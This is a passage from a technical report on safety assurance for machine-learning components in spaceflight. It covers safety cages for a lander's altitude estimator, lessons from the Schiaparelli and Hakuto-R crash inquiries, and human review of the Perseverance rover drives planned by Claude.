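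With normally distributed errors, two healthy estimators differ by more than this limit in 0.27 per cent of comparisons. At one comparison a second, a ten-minute descent would have 600 × 0.0027 = 1.6 false rejections on average. The table compares this limit with two looser ones. The last column shows how hard the lander would hit the ground if the learned estimate were too high by exactly the limit when braking began.

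| Limit | False rejections per descent | Chance of at least one | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 m (three standard deviations) | 1.6 | 80% | 21 m/s |
| 144 m (four) | 0.04 | 4% | 24 m/s |
| 180 m (five) | 0.0003 | 0.03% | 27 m/s |

Even the tightest limit lets through errors that would destroy the lander. The team therefore needs more precise estimates near the ground so that it can tighten the limit there.

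Averaging ten independent differences would also help, because it would reduce the standard deviation to 11.4 metres and the three-standard-deviation limit to 34 metres. If the learned estimate is always 60 metres too high, averaging ten comparisons instead of using one raises the chance of detecting the error from 9 to 99 per cent. But ten comparisons take ten seconds, and in that time the lander falls at least 400 metres, which is its entire stopping distance.

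A strict limit can cancel the benefit of a cage. Suppose the learned estimator alone would cause a crash in 1 per cent of descents. A cage with the 108-metre limit prevents nine in ten of these crashes, which leaves 0.1 per cent. But 80 per cent of descents have a false rejection, and if switching to the backup causes a crash in one in a hundred of those, the cage adds 0.8 percentage points. The total is 0.9 per cent, hardly better than the 1 per cent without a cage. With the 144-metre limit, the cage might prevent only eight in ten crashes, yet the total would drop to about 0.24 per cent.

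### Errors that both estimates share

All this assumes that the two estimators make independent mistakes. If they read the same lidar and it measures 80 metres too far, both altitudes are 80 metres too high and the difference between them doesn't change.

Partly shared errors are harder to notice. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference falls to √(20² + 30² − 2 × 0.5 × 20 × 30) = 26 metres. With the limit still at 108 metres, false rejections drop from 1.6 to about 0.03 per descent. A review board might take this drop as a sign that the cage works well, but it happens because part of each estimator's error no longer shows up in the comparison.

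Hardware can fail in the same way. ECSS's advice to separate the hardware of a learned component and its cage should still apply to the lander's estimator, even though the advice is meant for category B and the estimator drops to category C once it has a safeguard. The safeguard is the reason for the lower category, and that reason is lost if one power fault can disable both the estimator and the safeguard.

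### Schiaparelli: a check that worked and a response that did not

ESA's Schiaparelli lander reached Mars on 19 October 2016. It ran conventional software, but its altitude calculation shows how a shared error can defeat a safety cage. The software calculated the lander's orientation from a motion sensor's measurements of rotation. It then used that orientation to convert the radar's measurement of distance to the ground into an altitude.

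*EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) presents the findings of the official inquiry. When the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than the motion sensor could measure, and the sensor set a warning flag. While the flag was set, the software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were turning steadily at the sensor's maximum rate, although it was swinging back and forth. The project team believed the flag would last 15 milliseconds. It lasted about a second, according to an ESA statement quoted by Lakdawalla (2016). By then, the calculated orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, so the software treated the lander as nearly upside down. At the same rate, 15 milliseconds would have produced an error of only about 2.5 degrees.

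The radar worked correctly, but at a distance of 3.7 kilometres, the wrong orientation gave an altitude of roughly 3.7 × cos 165° = −3.6 kilometres, far below the ground. A software check compared the radar with the motion sensor and detected the mismatch for more than five seconds. But the designers had considered only radar faults, and the lander could not land without the radar, so the software began to use the radar data anyway and kept the wrong orientation.

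Within eight seconds, the lander had released the parachute, started the engines and shut them down again. The engines ran for three seconds, but they should have run for 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. The lander then fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the surface at about 150 metres per second.

The handbook's cage might not have prevented this. If a learned and a conventional estimator had both used the wrong orientation, they would have agreed on a negative altitude. An input check would have found nothing odd in the radar data, but an output check could have rejected the negative number.

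Tolker-Nielsen recommends several such checks. For example, an altitude cannot be negative, and it cannot drop from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in one second. The inquiry board also believed the lander might still have landed safely, because its software could have worked out its tilt from the radar. A simpler option could have been an inhibition that blocked engine shutdown while all the radar beams measured hundreds of metres to the ground, because that rule doesn't depend on the lander's orientation.

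Testing was unlikely to expose the problem. The simulations underestimated how much the parachute would swing the lander. The main contractor had built its own mathematical model of the motion sensor, and after the real sensor was delivered, nobody tested how it behaved beyond its limit. When NASA engineers later ran a more detailed parachute model, many of the simulated descents exceeded that limit. Design and verification had relied on the same wrong assumptions, a common cause of failure that adding processors cannot remove.

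### Hakuto-R: a check that rejected the truth

The Japanese company ispace lost its Hakuto-R Mission 1 lander on 26 April 2023 because of a safeguard. ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) explains that the measured altitude rose sharply when the lander flew over the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 kilometres high. The measurement, which came from a laser rangefinder according to SpaceNews, was correct.

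The software filtered out any reading too far from its own estimate, to protect the lander from a faulty sensor. It rejected this reading and went on excluding the sensor's data. The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second as planned, but it was about 5 kilometres too high when the software calculated its altitude as zero. It continued slowly downwards until it ran out of fuel and fell.

The lander had braked too early, which was supposed to be the milder failure. At 1 metre per second, it would have taken 83 minutes to descend the remaining 5 kilometres. Holding a lander up for that long takes as much fuel as changing its speed by 8,100 metres per second, more than four times the speed of a low lunar orbit.

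Loosening the limit would not have been a sensible remedy, because any limit based on the sensor's normal errors would still reject a jump of 3 kilometres. In the earlier example, where the difference has a standard deviation of 36 metres, such a jump is 83 standard deviations. The mistake was to leave the terrain out of the calculation, since a lander's distance to the ground can change by 3 kilometres in a moment even while its height above a fixed level changes gradually.

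The Schiaparelli inquiry's proposed check on sudden changes in altitude has the same weakness if engineers apply it to the distance from the ground, and so does ECSS's suggestion that the input check take earlier readings into account. Such a check should first use a map to correct for the terrain along the route. It should also be able to accept a rejected sensor again. After the lander passes the cliff, a healthy rangefinder's readings will keep agreeing with one another and with the lander's speed. If ten in a row do so, a change in the ground is more likely than a broken sensor.

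Whether the handbook's gate would have saved Hakuto-R depends on how the conventional estimator calculated altitude. If both estimators had used the rangefinder, their estimates would have jumped together and the gate would have accepted the new altitude. If the conventional estimator had instead predicted altitude from the lander's motion, the two estimates would have disagreed, and a referee that favoured the conventional one near the ground would have led to the same accident.

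ispace names a change of landing site as a major contributing factor. The company made the change after the critical design review, which it had completed in February 2021, and its later simulations did not adequately represent the terrain on the new route. For a learned estimator, a new site also changes the operational design domain, so the review board should see fresh evidence for the training data as well as for the cage.

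### Switching without a crash

Even when the safety cage correctly switches from one estimate to the other, the switch itself can endanger the lander. ECSS warns that switching to the backup can take a system through unsafe states.

Suppose the lander is falling at 40 metres per second, the learned altitude estimate is 400 metres and the conventional one is 300. If the software calculates speed from altitudes one second apart, switching from the learned estimate to the conventional one makes the lander appear to fall 140 metres in that second. The controller might respond with a violent burst of thrust.

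A switch in the other direction can be worse. Suppose the engines have just started at 400 metres, the correct altitude, and the gate switches to a conventional estimate of 520 metres. The controller stops the engines because it seems too early to brake. Three seconds later, the gate switches back. The lander is now 273 metres above the ground, descending at 44.9 metres per second, and needs 503 metres to stop.

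Designers can reduce these risks by having the backup keep its own estimate of speed throughout the descent, so that a switch does not create a false jump. They can also make the gate wait for a set time before switching back. Irreversible commands, such as releasing a parachute or shutting down the engines, should need confirmation from a separate measurement if they come soon after a switch. Schiaparelli released its parachute within three seconds of its software accepting the radar data.

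ECSS also advises engineers to look for new failure modes once they have designed the cage. The FMEA should therefore include a row for "correct reading rejected", with its effect on the whole lander. The team can test this failure by triggering false rejections in simulation at every stage of the descent while the learned estimator is working perfectly. ECSS recommends recording the inputs and outputs of both the learned component and the cage after a rejection. A lander should transmit these records immediately, because it may not survive to send them later. The data Schiaparelli sent to an orbiter during its descent gave the inquiry much of its evidence.

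### When no conventional check exists

The handbook's advice on what to put in a safety cage is "Do not mitigate ML with more ML." A second learned model may have the same gaps in its training data as the first, has its own failure modes, and is harder to qualify than conventional software. For measuring altitude, the advice is sound and fairly easy to follow.

The handbook's advice is harder to follow when the learned component looks for boulders and craters in pictures of the landing site. If a simple program could reliably tell a boulder from a shadow, the project would have less reason to train a network. A range check can't catch a missed boulder, because "no boulder" is a valid output. The handbook's input check is also difficult, because recognizing an unfamiliar picture may itself require a learned model. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin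 and colleagues (2024) nevertheless consider safety monitors or similar protection essential when perception functions are safety-critical.

One solution is to map the height of the ground with a scanning lidar and calculate the slopes with conventional software. A rise of 1 metre over 5 metres, for example, is a slope of about 11 degrees. The lidar adds mass, and small rocks may fall between its measuring points, but engineers can test the slope calculation in the usual way.

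If the lander can't carry a scanning lidar, adding a second network may still reduce the risk. Suppose the first network misses a dangerous boulder in 2 per cent of landings and the second would miss it in 5 per cent. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss it in 0.1 per cent of landings. If the second network missed half the boulders that the first one missed, the figure would be 1 per cent. The second network would still halve the risk, but a safety case that assumed independence would understate the remaining risk tenfold.

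In its lunar example, ECSS mentions a second learned algorithm as an option but prefers a conventional one. A reasonable compromise is to let a second network veto a landing site without counting it as a safeguard that lowers the first network's criticality category. The number of vetoes also needs a limit, because a lander that rejects every site will run out of fuel.

ECSS expects that better verification methods will eventually let some AI functions run without a safety cage. For networks that interpret images, this still looks distant, because the docking proofs described earlier work only for systems with few inputs.

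Two landing projects from 2026 show the kind of work that has to come before a learned component can steer a landing. *Practicing for Safe Landings on the Moon and Beyond* (NASA, 2026) reports that a drone carried NASA's Safe and Precise Landing guidance and navigation system on 27 August. *LandCam-X* (ESA, 2026) describes a camera on the Griffin-1 lander, which, as of October, was due to leave for the Moon later that year. Neither agency describes a learned component that steers the landing, and LandCam-X only records pictures.

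Those recordings could still be very useful for testing an algorithm. Griffin's navigation system will log its position, speed and orientation at the same time, so engineers can replay the descent and compare the algorithm's answers with the lander's recorded path. They will need to allow for errors in that path, and even a large number of pictures will cover only one descent over one stretch of ground.

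## Mars rover drives planned by a generative model

Unlike a falling lander, a Mars rover can stop and wait for instructions, but nobody can steer it live. When NASA's Perseverance rover made two drives planned by a generative model in December 2025, a radio signal took about 20 minutes to reach it. Operators therefore send the rover a plan made on Earth and see the result afterwards.

The plan is a series of waypoints, fixed locations where the rover starts following new instructions. They are usually no more than 100 metres apart. Human planners had chosen them for 28 years, but for these two drives Claude, a vision-language model made by the AI company Anthropic, proposed them. A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in pictures and text and writes text in reply. Claude is a general-purpose model, whereas engineers trained each of the other networks in this report for one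 job.

A bad route can end a mission. Spirit, an earlier NASA rover, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

### Planning the two drives

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates Perseverance for NASA, reports in *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) that the model received images from HiRISE, a camera orbiting Mars, and slope data from height maps. The model identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous route with waypoints. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

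Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes the planning procedure. JPL's engineers supplied Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with data and experience from years of driving the rover. The model joined ten-metre segments into a path, then reviewed and revised its own draft. It also wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format NASA developed for its earlier Mars rovers.

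According to Anthropic, JPL's engineers reviewed the AI's plans and made minor changes, so JPL's statement that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners" can describe only the draft. In one narrow corridor, ground-level pictures that the model had not received showed the sand ripples on both sides more clearly, so the drivers split the route more finely there. People also planned the first stretch of the second drive from the rover's own pictures, according to the caption to NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI*.

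"Minor" is a supplier's description of its own product, and neither organisation says how many waypoints people changed. Two successful drives are also very little evidence, since even if they were independent, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 78 per cent of such drives fail. The drives also followed the corrected plans, so they are weaker evidence of how the model's drafts would have performed.

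There is little evidence of later use. In August 2026, *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) reported that NASA was testing an AI tool to prepare the rover's routes, but this may refer to the December drives. In October, JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) still stated that rover planners on Earth chose the waypoints. By then the rover had driven 45 kilometres, about 1 per cent of it in the two December drives.

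### The checks around the model

Before sending the commands, JPL ran them through a "digital twin", a software replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. JPL says it did this to make sure that the commands were compatible with the flight software. According to Anthropic, the simulation also predicted the rover's positions and any hazards along the route.

Like a code coverage figure, the number of variables measures how much the engineers examined, but not whether the simulated ground matches Mars. If the simulation and the model rely on the same orbital maps, a soft patch missing from the maps will be missing from both. The drivers' review is more independent because they can look at pictures taken on the ground.

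The last check is AutoNav, the conventional self-driving software on board the rover. As the rover drives, AutoNav photographs the terrain, builds a 3D map of hazards and chooses a course between waypoints. The rover has covered more than 90 per cent of its total distance this way. NASA's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows AutoNav comparing possible paths from moment to moment during the second drive. If the model's route runs straight through a boulder, AutoNav can steer around the boulder, much as a safety cage replaces an unsafe command.

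AutoNav probably protects the rover better against boulders than against sand. Loose sand can be as flat as firm ground, so it is hard to detect on a map of the terrain's shape. Much of the protection against loose sand, which trapped the Spirit rover, therefore has to come from the planned route and the people who review it. The one correction that Anthropic describes in detail concerned sand ripples.

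AutoNav may choose routes only inside "keep-in zones" marked on the map. These zones need as much review as the waypoints, because AutoNav can enter any soft sand inside them. NASA's caption does not identify who drew the zones.

### Assurance without the training data

JPL could not start with the training data, as the ECSS handbook's guidance does, because Anthropic chose the data for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a general model's training. JPL therefore can't check those data for wrong labels, count the pictures of sand ripples in them or compare them with the operational design domain.

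Leakage is also hard to rule out. NASA publishes pictures and maps from its rovers, so a test on old drives might include routes that were in the pretraining data. New drives would be a cleaner test. JPL could run the model in shadow mode, letting it plan each day's drive without sending the plan to Mars, and have experienced drivers mark any dangerous waypoints.

The project does control the driving data it supplies, but Perseverance has never become permanently stuck, so its past routes include no fatal mistakes. The team would have to add dangerous examples from Spirit's drives or from simulations.

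At the model layer, the main problem is a wrong answer that sounds plausible. The model might mistake sand for bedrock and give a convincing explanation for its route. It might also swap two digits, turning a coordinate of 48 metres into 84. The command would still be valid Rover Markup Language, but the waypoint would be 36 metres off. A program could catch this error if the new position lay outside a keep-in zone, but checking the format would not reveal the mistake about the sand.

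Asking the model to criticise its own route helps catch careless errors, but it may misread the image the same way again. NASA suggests generating several answers and checking whether they agree. Disagreement is a useful warning and stronger evidence than agreement, since five runs of the same model can all mistake the same sand for rock.

A record of use helps to justify flying an operating system such as VxWorks, but the model's record counts for less if its supplier can replace one version with another. Suppose JPL wants to show that fewer than 1 per cent of the model's plans contain a dangerous waypoint. By the 3/n rule, it needs about 300 plans without one. At one drive a day, collecting them would take ten months, and a new version would need fresh evidence.

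The team could test each new version of the model within days if it had a stored set of, say, 300 past cases in which experts had marked the dangerous ground. The cases would have to stay out of the supplier's training data. The prompts and driving data would also have to stay fixed, or the team could not tell which change had caused a different result.

### NASA's guidance and the public record

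The table compares four recommendations from topic 8.25 of NASA's software handbook with what JPL, NASA and Anthropic have published about the two drives.

| Subject | What NASA recommends | What the public accounts contain |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Document the source, licensing and representativeness of every dataset | The orbital camera and the type of slope data; a general mention of past driving data; nothing on pretraining data |
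| Version control | Record versions of models, prompts, tools and test data | The names Claude and Claude Code, without a model version or prompts |
| Approval gates | Require approval for an agent's actions and define the limits of its authority | A simulation and a review by engineers before upload, without the criteria for approval |
| Measured oversight | Measure how often people override the model and how long they spend on the task | One correction described in detail, and an estimate that planning time will halve |

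Outsiders can clearly see only the approval gate, though JPL may keep much fuller records internally, and press releases are not the place for a complete assurance file. The missing model version is the most surprising gap, because it would take one line to publish and nobody can repeat the test without it.

The accounts do not mention an AI safety case either. A waypoint in soft sand could contribute to a hazard, and this is one of NASA's criteria for safety-critical software. It is reasonable to defend the December drives on the grounds that the model only drafts a route and the people who approve it control the rover, but that defence depends on how reliably the reviewers notice a dangerous waypoint.

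### Reviewing a planner that is usually right

JPL uses simulation, reviews and AutoNav because human planners make mistakes, and it has never been able to inspect their thinking directly. These checks also work on routes drawn by a model. On this view, the model's pretraining data matter much less than they would for a thruster controller, because several checks can catch a bad route before the rover gets stuck.

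Some experimental evidence supports this. Singh and Szajnfarber, in INCOSE's systems engineering magazine *INSIGHT* (2026), cite a 2012 study by Griner on planning drone routes. When people could edit the waypoints of a path generated by an algorithm, the results were about as good as when people set all the waypoints themselves, and better in more difficult environments. The results were worst when people marked general areas for the algorithm to pass through. JPL's arrangement is close to the first of these, although Griner's algorithm was not a vision-language model.

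Automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily, would weaken the argument if it made people check the model's output less carefully as they got used to it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. A rover planner would make the first kind of error by approving a waypoint the model proposed in sand, and the second by missing a ripple field the model left off its list of hazards.

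The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably. Both conditions apply to rover drivers, since moving a waypoint takes work and a long run of good routes would improve their opinion of the planner. The size of the effect may differ, though, because rover drivers are trained and have a mission at stake.

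Plans may be especially persuasive. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning with coding agents, cites research in which people wrongly trusted plans that seemed plausible. It also cites a study of experienced programmers who took longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. JPL's engineers estimate that the model will halve planning time, and they should measure whether it does, including the time spent on review.

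A decline in reviewers' attention can outweigh an improvement in the model. If 2 per cent of drafts contain a dangerous waypoint and reviewers catch 90 per cent of those drafts, 0.2 per cent of approved plans are dangerous. If a new version of the model halves the share of dangerous drafts to 1 per cent, but reviewers catch only 60 per cent of them after a year of good routes, the share of approved plans that are dangerous doubles to 0.4 per cent.

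NASA recommends measuring how often people override the model, but a fall from 20 to 5 per cent of waypoints could mean either that the model has improved or that reviewers have stopped looking closely. To find out which, the team could occasionally put a known error into a draft plan and see whether reviewers find it, with a safeguard to keep the altered plan from reaching Mars. If reviewers found 18 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate would lie between about 68 and 99 per cent. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI in drug development, also treats human review as a control that needs its own validation.

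Reviewers could also mark the dangerous ground before they see the model's route. *Trusting the Tool* reports that deciding before seeing a recommendation reduces over-reliance. Marking the ground first would use up some of the time that the model saves, but I expect most review boards would accept that for a route that could strand the rover.

The reviewer's workload also matters. Singh and Szajnfarber simulated a vehicle crossing a minefield, with 21 ways of dividing the work between people and AI. In one, a person approved the AI's judgement of each road or replaced it. As the map grew from 25 to 225 junctions, the risk rose under this arrangement but stayed steady under one that left judging the roads to AI. Singh and Szajnfarber assumed that people become less accurate and more willing to approve with every decision, so the simulation doesn't measure how much real reviewers tire. JPL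 hopes that AI will help rovers make drives of a kilometre or more. A kilometre divided into ten-metre segments would give reviewers 100 to check, four times as many as on 10 December.

Reviewers' ability to spot bad routes could also fade. Today's reviewers have planned routes themselves and know where a rover gets into trouble. Anthropic lists less time spent on training as a benefit of using the model, but people who have rarely planned a drive may find it harder to spot errors in one. Regular planning without the model would preserve that skill and supply routes for comparison.

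### Running the model on the rover

Matt Wallace, who manages JPL's exploration systems office, has suggested putting intelligent systems on rovers, helicopters and drones. Perseverance already runs one kind of AI, On Board Planner, which has adjusted the rover's schedule to actual conditions since October 2023 (Chien, Francis and Gaines, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, 2026). It has raised science productivity by more than 10 per cent, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s productivity* (2026). On Board Planner schedules the rover's activities but doesn't choose where it goes, as a route planner does.

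If Claude or a similar model planned routes on board without review, drivers would no longer check them, and the full simulation would probably be lost too. Watching from Earth would not replace these checks, because commands to stop would arrive too late. The drive on 10 December took two and a half hours, at an average of 1.6 metres a minute. At that speed, with a delay of 20 minutes each way, the rover would travel about 66 metres between taking a picture that showed a hazard and receiving the command to stop.

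Running the model on the rover would let it use fresh ground-level pictures, which it lacked in December, and would keep its version fixed until the team uploaded another. But the team would have to compress a large model to fit a flight computer, test the compressed version again, and protect it from radiation.

The model's level of authority would matter more than where it runs. In *VLM-Empowered Multi-Mode System for Efficient and Safe Planetary Navigation*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use a vision-language model only to judge how difficult the terrain is. The rover then switches to a suitable navigation mode, and separate modules map the ground and plan the path. In *OWLS*, Ku, Tevere and colleagues (2026) give the model a more direct role. The model scores every pixel of a camera image for how easy the ground looks to cross, and a planner uses the scores to set the rover's speed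 and path. They tested this on a physical rover and on simulated Mars and Moon rovers. Their method needs only a camera to judge the terrain, so a patch of sand that looks firm could mislead the whole system.

If nobody reviewed the planner's drives, JPL would need a conventional check that does not depend on the model's interpretation of the image. AutoNav could continue to handle rocks and slopes. For sand, the rover could compare how far its wheels have turned with how far it has moved, and stop if the difference is too large. If the wheels turn through 10 metres but the rover advances only 6, it is slipping by 40 per cent. The slip limit has to be low enough that the rover stops while it can still back out, and engineers can determine that limit on test beds on Earth.
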